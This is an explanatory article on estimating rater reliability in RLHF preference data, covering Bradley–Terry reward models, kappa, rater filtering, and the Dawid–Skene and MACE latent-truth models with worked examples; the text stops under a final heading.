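# Rater reliability scores and agreement with researchers as the standard of correctness in preference data

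## How rater judgments are checked before they train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. The judgments come mostly from paid contractors, called raters. Some raters click through the work without reading, and others read closely but still disagree with one another. Developers therefore estimate how reliable each rater is, and they give less weight to the judgments of less reliable raters or discard them.

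Estimating a rater's reliability requires a reference standard to compare the rater's answers with. The standard may be other raters' answers, a set of answers fixed in advance, or the labels of the researchers who run the project. A rater whose answers differ from the standard often enough counts as unreliable.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on example answers that raters wrote. The work after that has four steps.

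Raters first compare outputs. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The developer then pools the comparisons, turning whatever votes exist on each pair into a training label. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so its answers earn higher scores. Raters don't judge the answers in this last step, so bad labels harm the language model through the reward model.

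The usual formula for the third step is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with an edition dated September 2026, derives in full. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

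The predicted probability $P$ that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero gives each answer an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training lowers $-\log P$ for the answer that the label marks as preferred, which raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown, and both may be right or both wrong.

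### Several raters on one item

Much preference data has a single vote per comparison. *MultiPref*, a public dataset, has four, two from raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, but kept only one of the four votes, chosen at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

Disagreement between raters is visible only when an item gets more than one vote. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, give the standard reason for paying for several. Some workers on crowdsourcing sites maximize their pay by answering fast and at random, and redundant labels let researchers recover the right answer anyway. The simplest method is majority vote, in which every vote counts the same and the most common answer becomes the label. It fails when several careless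 raters share a habit, such as always choosing the first option. It also needs a rule for ties, which can be common. In the data behind *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts judged each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a majority vote among the experts would have needed a tie-breaking rule for about half the items.

To describe how far raters agree overall, researchers can report raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data. Two people tossing coins would reach 50%, though, and they would reach more if the coins favored one side. Chance-corrected agreement, usually some version of a statistic called kappa, takes this into account:

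$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often raters use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If InstructGPT's raters had picked the first and second answer equally often, with no ties, their 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45. For ratings on a scale, a weighted version of kappa penalizes a large gap between two raters more heavily than a small one.

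### Four points at which developers discount raters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help declining a wedding invitation. Answer A is a polite two-line message. Answer B is longer and warmer, and proposes a dinner with the couple after the honeymoon. Of five raters, Ana, Ben and Carla prefer A, while David and Ewa prefer B.

A developer can screen out some of these raters at recruitment, before they see the item. The roughly 200 raters for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and OpenAI chose its contractors for InstructGPT partly by a screening test. If David and Ewa fail such a test, the vote on the wedding message is three to nothing. The dataset contains no votes from rejected raters, so anyone who reads it later will think the item was easy to judge.

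Developers also test raters during the work. They include gold questions, whose answers have been fixed beforehand, or simpler attention checks, and remove raters who miss too many. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 151 of 972 judgments were removed for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs of responses or other abnormal behavior. If Ana fails, her vote is removed and the vote on the wedding message is tied at two to two.

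Developers can also check raters without prepared answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes tracking each user's choices between a stronger and a weaker model over time, because attentive users should favor the stronger one more often, while inattentive users should pick at random. The reference standard is then the developer's view of which model is better, so a user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

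The third point is pooling the raters' votes. If Ana, Ben and Carla choose A while David and Ewa choose B, a majority vote gives A. Weighting each vote by the rater's reliability score can give B instead. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla each have a score of 0.55 and David and Ewa each have 0.9, A totals 1.65 and B totals 1.8.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used a different rule. Three to five raters scored each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three votes closest to one another, averaged them and rounded. Suppose Ana and Ben vote −2, Carla −1, David 1 and Ewa 2. The three closest votes are −2, −2 and −1, and their average rounds to −2. The item enters the dataset as a preference for the first response, and David's and Ewa's votes have no effect on the label.

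To guard against excessive disagreement, the same team excluded comparisons on which even the three closest votes lay more than two points apart. This rule can only exclude comparisons with three or four votes. A comparison with five votes is always kept and treated as settled, even if the raters split three to two. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five votes must fall on the same side, and votes on the same side are never more than two points apart.

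What remains is the fitting of the reward model. If the label says simply "A", the loss on this item keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, and only the other training examples hold it back. A developer can instead keep the split as a soft label, the share of raters who preferred each answer, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with four datasets, among them *MultiPref* and two from the HelpSteer series. With three votes out of five the loss becomes

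$$-0.6\,\log P(A \succ B) - 0.4\,\log P(B \succ A)$$

and it is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 60%, a score gap of about 0.41. (Feeding in all five votes as separate examples has the same effect.) Reliability weighting can enter here too. If the developer counts David and Ewa at half a vote each, the target rises from 60% to 75% and the gap from 0.41 to 1.10. The reward model then learns that A is clearly better, though not one rater has changed their mind.

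### The circular problem

Each of these interventions improves the data only if the raters it gives less weight were the ones in error. Hovy and colleagues point out that someone who knew which raters to trust could work out the correct answers, but that the only sure way to know which raters to trust is to have the correct answers already. To discount David and Ewa over the wedding message, a developer must already believe that A is the better answer, or must have learned from other items that the two are poor judges, and the same question arises for those items.

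MACE, the method Hovy and colleagues developed, estimates the unknown correct answer together with each rater's trustworthiness, an approach that goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. They could check the results because they worked on tasks that had expert labels, such as choosing the right sense of a word. No expert labels exist for the wedding message unless somebody writes them.

Agreement among raters can be measured without an answer key, but it is a flawed measure of quality because, as Hovy and colleagues also describe, removing the raters who agree least with the rest always raises the agreement score, whether or not their labels were bad. This process has no natural stopping point and can continue until only one rater is left.

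This makes a high kappa hard to interpret when the developer has already filtered the data. Few public details of the practice are available. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the largest recent release. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each response and added two more when the first three disagreed widely. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at the start, 0.706 after improvements to the process, and 0.791 in the final data. Some of the rise may be real improvement, because the team clarified guidelines that had confused raters. But the team also kept only the three closest ratings of up to five, its labeling contractor Scale AI removed the work of raters it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement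 with others, and a final filter dropped about 10% of the samples for disagreement. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations, which would have raised kappa even if every discarded rating had been thoughtful.

One argument for the filtering is that the resulting data produced a higher-scoring reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 that scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The same base model scored 79.1% and 73.9% when trained on two older and larger public datasets. But HelpSteer2 also differed from those datasets in the answers that raters saw and the kind of ratings they gave, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. RewardBench also has its own labels for which answer is better, so the question of whose judgment counts as correct applies to the benchmark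 too.

### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Whether David and Ewa made a mistake depends partly on what the developer asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labeling. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply the guidelines' rule whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive labeling, they report their own view, much as they would in a survey.

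To show the difference, the team gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters, who marked each post as hateful or not.

| Group | What the raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
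| Control | The prescriptive question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The table also shows why raw agreement misleads. Raters agreed 73.9% of the time, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The control group's result matters most for practice. Telling raters that criteria exist and giving them a brief definition had no measurable effect on agreement, and only the detailed guidelines raised it. High agreement in the prescriptive group shows that people can apply the same rule in the same way, but it is not evidence that the rule is correct. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule may disregard the beliefs of minorities.

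If raters of the wedding message were instructed to prefer the shortest answer that does the job, either David and Ewa got it wrong or the guidelines were unclear about what the job was. This is prescriptive labeling, in which disagreement is an error. If the developer instead asked raters which message they would rather send, the labeling is descriptive and the three-to-two split is the result. A majority label discards part of that result.

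Röttger and colleagues qualify that rule of thumb by noting that people can also make mistakes when they report their own views, and that a mistake looks the same in the votes as a sincere minority opinion. Views can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that some three-to-two splits would reverse if the same five people judged again a few days later, even if none of them were careless.

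Preference data for chatbots tends to mix the two kinds of labeling. Wang and colleagues asked the HelpSteer3 raters which response was better, which sounds like a request for an opinion, but also told them to penalize answers in the wrong language and to look for sufficient comments in code. When a comparison failed their disagreement filter, they took this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Only the second is a rater's mistake, but the filter treats both alike. Lambert still lists as open questions whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as signal, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

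## The Dawid–Skene and MACE models of rater reliability

Methods for scoring raters without an answer key come from medicine, where several doctors may assess the same patient and record different things, with no way to check who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each doctor's error rates from the recorded answers alone. They used a latent-truth model, which assumes that every item has one correct answer that nobody observes.

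Dawid and Skene's data cover 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form on each patient and graded the patient's health on a four-point scale. One of them graded the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient received seven grades. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these grades with newer software. They estimated that about 38% of patients belonged in category 1, 41% in 2, 14% in 3 and 8% in 4. For 40 patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 100%. For one of the others, it gave category 2 a probability of 60% and category 1 40%.

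A year later, Skene took part in a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), in which ten anaesthetists judged fitness for surgery from the data of 200 patients. Using kappa, the researchers found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other. They also estimated one fitness category for each patient by maximum likelihood. The abstracts of the 1979 and 1980 papers both put the word "true" in quotation marks.

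### Prevalence, confusion matrices and the likelihood

Besides the true answers, the model has two sets of unknowns: the prevalences of the categories and the raters' confusion matrices. The prevalence $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true category is $k$. Each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. The entry $e^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct answer, and each row adds up to 1. In the refitted data, the anaesthetist who graded everyone three times graded a patient whose true category was 1 as 1 with probability 0.86, as 2 with probability 0.10, and as 3 and 4 with probability 0.02 each.

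A matrix records more about a rater than a single accuracy figure can. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to the judgments of five dentists who checked X-rays for cavities. Four were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, and the fifth had the opposite pattern. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported a cavity. Counting disagreements with the majority would make this dentist look bad, but the matrix describes someone who reports cavities more readily and misses fewer of them.

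Write $y_{ij}$ for rater $j$'s answer on item $i$. If the item's true category were $k$, the probability of all the answers to it would be the product of the matching entries, one from each rater's matrix. Since nobody knows $k$, the model averages this product over the categories, using the prevalences as weights, and then multiplies the results for all the items:

$$L(\pi, e) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j} e^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

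This is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers given the prevalences and matrices. Fitting the model means finding the prevalences and matrices that maximize it.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters make errors independently of each other, given an item's true label. Two doctors who learned the same bad habit from one teacher violate this assumption, as do two raters who both overrate long answers. The model also uses the same confusion matrix for all of a rater's items, whether they are easy or hard.

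### The EM algorithm

The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm gets around the circular problem by starting from a guess at the true categories. It then alternates between estimating the matrices by counting and estimating the categories with Bayes' rule.

1. **Start.** For each item, guess the probability $T_{ik}$ that the true category is $k$. The usual guess is the share of raters who chose $k$, which Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, call soft majority voting.
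2. **M-step.** Take these probabilities as given and count. The prevalence of $k$ is the average of $T_{ik}$ over all the items. A rater's matrix entry is the share of the items in category $k$ to which the rater answered $l$, where each item counts in proportion to $T_{ik}$:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad e^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

   Here $I$ is the number of items, and the sums for rater $j$ run over the items that rater $j$ answered.

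3. **E-step.** Take the prevalences and matrices as given and recompute the probability of each category for each item:

$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j e^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j e^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can settle on a local maximum instead of the global one.

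The five raters of the wedding message can show how it works. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each rater one accuracy instead of a full matrix and assume that A and B are right equally often. The five judge ten comparisons, and David and Ewa agree with each other on all of them. On three comparisons, Ana, Ben and Carla all vote with them. On another three, one of the trio votes against them, a different one each time. On three more, two of the trio vote against them, a different pair each time. On the tenth, the wedding message, Ana, Ben and Carla choose A, and David and Ewa choose B.

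The starting guess is the majority's answers. David and Ewa each match them on nine comparisons, so the first M-step gives those two an accuracy of 0.9. Ana, Ben and Carla each match them on seven and get 0.7. The E-step then uses these accuracies to re-estimate the answer for the wedding message. If B is right, two raters with accuracy 0.9 were correct and three with accuracy 0.7 were wrong, which has a probability of $0.9^2 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.0219$. If A is right, the probability of these votes is $0.7^3 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0034$. After one round, B therefore has a probability of 86%, even though the majority chose A.

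The next M-step raises David and Ewa to 0.98 and lowers the others to 0.62. (Starting from vote shares instead of majority winners only slows this down, with B getting 51% after one round and 89% after two.) The accuracy estimates converge to exactly 1 for David and Ewa and 0.6 for the others. An estimate of exactly 1 means that a person cannot make a mistake, and ten comparisons are weak evidence for that. Pullin and colleagues observe that EM often produces such estimates, and that the 1979 paper contains examples. They prefer a Bayesian version, which keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1 by adding a prior, a mild initial assumption about the raters.

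David and Ewa gained influence by consistently agreeing with each other. They might agree because both judge well or because they have similar tastes, and their votes would look the same either way.

### From accuracy to voting weight

For items with two options, the E-step reduces to a weighted vote. Let rater $j$ be right with probability $p_j$, whichever option is correct. A vote for A then has probability $p_j$ if A is right and $1-p_j$ if B is right, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds in favor of A by $p_j/(1-p_j)$. A vote for B divides the odds by the same number. Because the model treats the raters' errors as independent, the factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

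$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_{j \text{ chose } A} w_j \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ chose } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

If one option is correct more often than the other, the right-hand side also includes the logarithm of the ratio of their prevalences.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have an accuracy of 0.6 and David and Ewa 0.9. Each vote from the first group weighs 0.41 and each from the second 2.20. The first group's three votes for A total 1.22, and the second group's two votes for B total 4.39. The difference of 3.18 corresponds to odds of 24 to 1 for B, or a probability of 0.96 that B is correct.

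A rater's weight grows steeply as their accuracy approaches 1. One rater with an accuracy of 0.9 outvotes five with 0.6, and one with 0.99 outvotes two with 0.9. If EM estimates David's accuracy as exactly 1, his weight is infinite, and no number of good but imperfect raters can outvote him.

When a model gives each rater a full confusion matrix, the weight of a rater's vote depends on which answer it is for. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example with two categories, the second four times as common as the first, and three raters with the following matrices:

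| Rater | Answers 1 when truth is 1 | Answers 1 when truth is 2 | This rater's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

Category 1 has the majority of votes, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. The first two raters often answer 1 by mistake, so their votes for it are weak evidence, while the third rater seldom answers 2 unless 2 is right. Part of the result comes from the prevalences. If both categories were equally common, category 1 would have a probability of 0.34, and category 2 would still be more probable.

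### Raters who do worse than chance

A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of zero, and below 0.5 the weight is negative. If Ewa's estimated accuracy is 0.3, her weight is −0.85, and her vote for B moves the estimate toward A. A rater with an accuracy of 0.1 is as informative as one with an accuracy of 0.9, provided the model has correctly identified which of them is usually wrong.

Raykar and Yu call a rater "malicious" if $\alpha + \beta < 1$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the rater answers 1 when the truth is 1, and $\beta$ is the probability that the rater answers 0 when the truth is 0. The definition depends only on these two probabilities, so it covers saboteurs but also someone who misread the instructions and marked the worse response every time, or someone whose taste ran opposite to that of the other raters.

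Their spammer score measures something else, whether a rater's answers depend on the item at all:

$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

A rater who is always right or always wrong has a spammer score of 1. One who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.64. A rater scores 0 if the correct answer has no effect on how often they give each answer. Accuracy can miss such raters. If the first option is right on 90% of items, someone who always clicks it is 90% accurate but has a spammer score of 0.

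Raykar and Yu built an algorithm, SpEM, that repeatedly removes spammers and re-estimates the labels from the remaining raters. They simulated five good raters and up to 100 spammers on 100 items. SpEM caught almost 90% of the spammers, while a simple cut-off on the estimates from ordinary EM caught about 40%. SpEM's labels were only slightly better, because ordinary EM already gives very little weight to raters whose scores are near zero. Estimating reliability was of little use in two other simulations. When one of the two answers was rare, majority voting seemed to do better than either algorithm, since there were few items from which to estimate how raters handled that answer. When each rater labeled only a few items, all three methods produced labels of about the same quality.

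Negative weights also reveal a symmetry in the model. For two-option items, swapping every estimated answer and every prevalence, and replacing each accuracy $p_j$ with $1-p_j$, leaves the likelihood unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well whether most raters are right or most are wrong, and choosing between the two solutions requires something besides the votes. One option is to start EM from the majority vote. Pullin and colleagues instead use a prior equivalent to about eight imagined earlier answers per category from each rater, 60% of them correct. Both methods amount to assuming that raters are more often right than wrong. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, chose the orientation with a small sample of expert labels, for example five items per category. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of adversarial raters in their own data,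 but they warn that with too many of them the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

### MACE: copying the truth or guessing

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, around the crowdworker who answers without reading. It assumes that a rater does one of two things on each item. With probability $\theta_j$, the rater's trustworthiness, she gives the true label. Otherwise she guesses from a fixed personal habit, $\xi_j$, a list of the probabilities with which she picks each label regardless of the item. A worker who always clicks the first option has $\theta = 0$ and a $\xi$ that puts all its probability on that option. Together these two cases give

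$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ answers } l \mid \text{truth is } k) = \theta_j\,[l = k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

where $[l=k]$ is 1 if the answer is the true label and 0 if it is not. Trustworthiness is not the same as accuracy, since a guess can be right by luck. With two options, a rater with $\theta = 0.8$ who guesses evenly is right 90% of the time.

In MACE, any answer that differs from the true label counts as a guess, even if the rater thought carefully and made an honest mistake. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is not how crowdworkers behave, but they accept it because a model with few parameters is less likely to fit coincidences in the data. With four labels, Dawid–Skene has twelve free parameters per rater and MACE has four.

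Fitting MACE by EM again alternates between guessing the hidden facts and re-estimating the parameters. For each possible true label, the algorithm calculates how likely it is that a rater was copying. If her answer differs from that label, the probability is zero. If it matches, the probability is

$$\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}}$$

Suppose Carla has $\theta = 0.5$ and picks the first option 95% of the time when she guesses. When she correctly answers "first", the probability that she was paying attention is only 51%, compared with 95% when she correctly answers "second". Her new $\theta$ is the average of these probabilities over her items, weighted by how likely each true label is, and her new $\xi$ is estimated from the answers that look like guesses. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the solution with the highest likelihood.

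The MACE paper also fits a second version of the model with Variational Bayes (VB), an approximate way of combining the data with priors. The prior on $\theta$ is a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. This reflects a belief that almost all raters either try or don't care.

MACE can also use gold questions, which Hovy and colleagues call control items. The algorithm fixes the true label of each control item during the E-step, and the item is then used only to adjust the trust estimates. A wrong answer lowers the weight of that rater's votes on everything else but doesn't exclude the rater. On two of their test tasks, Hovy and colleagues supplied labels for a growing share of the items. They compared MACE with a baseline that used those labels where available and the majority vote elsewhere. MACE was more accurate for the same number of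 known labels, especially when there were few.

### A rater who always opposes the others

For two-option items the relation between the models is simple. Substituting MACE's formula into the definitions of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives

$$\alpha_j + \beta_j - 1 = \theta_j$$

so a rater's spammer score is just $\theta_j^2$. Since $\theta_j$ is a probability and cannot be negative, $\alpha_j + \beta_j$ cannot fall below 1. With two options, then, MACE without its priors is a Dawid–Skene model that assumes the options are equally common and excludes raters who do worse than chance. This also removes the mirror-image solution, which is why MACE can start from random values instead of the majority vote.

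Suppose Ewa votes against the other four raters on a hundred comparisons in a row, and those four mostly agree with one another. Dawid–Skene estimates an accuracy near zero for her and reverses her votes, so each vote she casts for B raises the estimated probability of A. MACE cannot estimate a $\theta$ below 0 for her, so it treats her answers as guesses, and her votes stop affecting the estimated labels.

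Whether it is better to reverse Ewa's votes, as Dawid–Skene does, or ignore them, as MACE does, depends on why she disagrees, and neither model has a parameter for the reason. If she swapped the two buttons by mistake, reversing her votes recovers her actual judgments, while ignoring them discards a hundred good answers. If she likes a different kind of message, both models lose her opinion, and Dawid–Skene also counts it as support for the opposite one.

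### How well the estimates match expert labels

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three crowdsourced tasks that also had expert labels. Raters decided whether one piece of text follows from another (textual entailment), judged the order of events (temporal), and picked the meaning of a word in context (word sense). Each item had ten labels from raters.

| | Textual entailment | Temporal order | Word sense |
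| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 800 | 462 | 177 |
| Raters | 164 | 76 | 34 |
| Correlation with proficiency: raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with proficiency: Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with proficiency: MACE, EM | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with proficiency: MACE, VB | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Label accuracy: majority vote | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
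| Label accuracy: MACE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The correlations show how well each method ranks the raters. MACE with VB reaches 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, against 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average raw agreement with the others. The prior can make a large difference when the data do little to distinguish one rater from another. On the word sense task, nearly everyone answered nearly every item correctly, and the EM version reached only 0.44.

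The gain in label accuracy is much smaller. It is roughly 24 items out of 800 on textual entailment and about five items on temporal order. Paun and colleagues reran the temporal order comparison and put majority vote at 0.94, level with all the models they tried. On word sense there was nothing to gain. A majority vote is already hard to beat when each item has ten votes from mostly competent people.

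Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on 20 simulated raters, varying how many were good, meaning right 95% of the time. The rest were spammers, who either answered at random or always chose the first label. MACE needed fewer good raters than majority voting to recover the right answers. Spammers who always chose the first label were harder to deal with than random ones, because they agree with each other. When spammers outnumbered good raters, the version of MACE trained with variational Bayes (VB) did worse than the one trained with expectation-maximization (EM), because its priors no longer suited the pool of raters.

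Accuracy also rises if MACE labels only the items on which it is most confident. With VB and the most confident 90% of items, accuracy reached 0.96 on textual entailment and 0.97 on temporal order. Discarding the other 10% may be worthwhile for a corpus of word senses. In preference data, the discarded items would include many on which people want different things, so the reward model would be trained on fewer of these items.

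"Proficiency" in this experiment means the share of a rater's items on which she gave the expert label. MACE is unsupervised because it is fitted without those labels, but the evidence that it works is agreement with them. A correlation of 0.91 shows that $\theta$ predicts which raters agree with the experts on questions that have expert answers. Applying this result to the wedding message requires assuming that raters who agree with the others there are also the better judges.

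Hovy and colleagues estimated $\theta$ from the same answers they used to measure proficiency. According to Paun and colleagues, at least three quarters of the textual entailment raters labeled only 20 items each, and a person who is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 items. A lucky run raises both $\theta$ and measured proficiency, so the correlation between them probably overstates how well $\theta$ would predict a rater's next 20 answers.

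Passonneau and Carpenter preferred the Dawid–Skene model's labels to those of trained people. For 45 words, each with about 1,000 example sentences, they collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels for the word's meaning in each sentence. Trained college students had already labeled most of the same sentences, usually one student per sentence. For 42 of the 45 words, Dawid–Skene gave one meaning a probability above 0.99 in at least 80% of the sentences. The crowd labels cost a total of $0.33 per sentence, and the students' labels cost $0.70. The researchers estimated that a student's label carried no more information than a crowdworker's, so they judged a label inferred from many workers better than one from a single student.

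The argument against using one trained rater as the standard is strong. The probabilities above 0.99 are less secure, because they assume that raters make errors independently, and 25 people who misread a definition in the same way would also produce them. Passonneau and Carpenter do say that confidence intervals must widen when difficult items make raters' answers correlate. Some of the disagreements between the students and the crowd may not have had a right answer. For the verb "meet", students chose the sense of filling a need in 19% of cases where the crowd's most popular choice was the sense of satisfying a condition. For "date", there was a similar split in 17% of cases. The next version of the dictionary dropped the crowd's sense of "meet" and the students' sense of "date".

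### Comparing the models on the same data

Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority vote. They used the three tasks from the MACE experiments and *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players mark whether a phrase introduces something new to a text, refers back to something, states a property or refers to nothing. The game supplied 43,161 labels from 294 players on 5,892 items. Its players vary far more in skill than the raters in the other datasets, and half of them labeled 13 items or fewer.

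| Method | How it treats raters and items | Textual entailment | *Phrase Detectives* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Every vote counts the same | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Multinomial | All raters share one confusion matrix | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty | Items differ, raters do not | 0.89 | not fitted |
| Dawid–Skene | Each rater has a separate matrix | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MACE | Each rater copies or guesses | 0.93 | 0.93 |
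| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | Separate matrices, pulled toward the average rater | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Logistic random effects | Both raters and items differ | 0.93 | not fitted |

Accuracy again means agreement with expert labels. The models that let raters differ do best, and the choice among them matters less on textual entailment than on the game data. The hierarchical model estimates each rater's matrix partly from those of all the raters, which helps when a rater has labeled few items. It did poorly on the game data because the average didn't describe either of the two kinds of player. A few skilled players did most of the work, and many others were weaker. The game data were too sparse for the models that include item difficulty.

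Since experts also disagree with one another, Paun and colleagues added a test that needs no expert labels. They hid a fifth of the votes at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and measured how much probability it gave to the hidden votes. Dawid–Skene did worst on the small word sense dataset, a sign that it had overfitted to chance patterns in the votes it was fitted to. The hierarchical models did better. However, this test measures how well a model predicts raters' votes, not how well it finds the right answers.

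The game's data also included a list of seven players who had confessed to spamming and 19 established good players. The typical spammer matched the expert labels 55% of the time and the typical good player 89%, but spammers reached as high as about 74% and good players fell as low as 59%. The spammers matched the experts this often because they almost always marked phrases as new, the most common correct answer. For one of them, Dawid–Skene estimated a probability of at least 0.92 of answering "new" whatever the true answer was, and MACE estimated a $\theta$ of 0. A pass mark of 70% agreement with the experts would have admitted some spammers and rejected some good players.

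### Current uses

Dawid–Skene is now a standard tool for pooling crowd labels. The data-labeling company Toloka describes the same two alternating steps in its documentation for Crowd-Kit, a software library for combining workers' answers. Researchers who train reward models have also adapted rater parameters to comparisons.

In much of the recent work, the raters are language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each language model as an annotator and fitting either Dawid–Skene or GLAD when kappa between the models is below 0.4, when one model seems to have a systematic bias, or when items vary in difficulty. GLAD gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. The choice between the two depends on the researcher's problem, because Dawid–Skene doesn't represent item difficulty and GLAD can't represent a bias toward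 particular answers. *AGORA* (2026) includes Dawid–Skene among methods for pooling the judgments of LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, on small evaluation sets.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene model to find grades that are likely to be wrong. It fits the model to the yes-or-no verdicts of a panel of LLM judges and ranks items by the entropy of the estimated answer, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both answers are equally likely. A simpler measure, the entropy of the votes themselves, is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong. Dawid–Skene can distinguish a unanimous panel of strong judges from a unanimous panel of weak ones. But it assumes that judges make errors independently, and language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. If every judge on a panel overrates confident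 prose, their agreement will raise the model's estimates of their accuracy.

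## What decides which answer counts as true

A latent-truth model estimates both the correct answers and the raters' accuracies from the same votes. A different set of answers may fit those votes equally well, or nearly as well, and the choice between the two sets then depends on an assumption about the raters.

### Two solutions with the same likelihood

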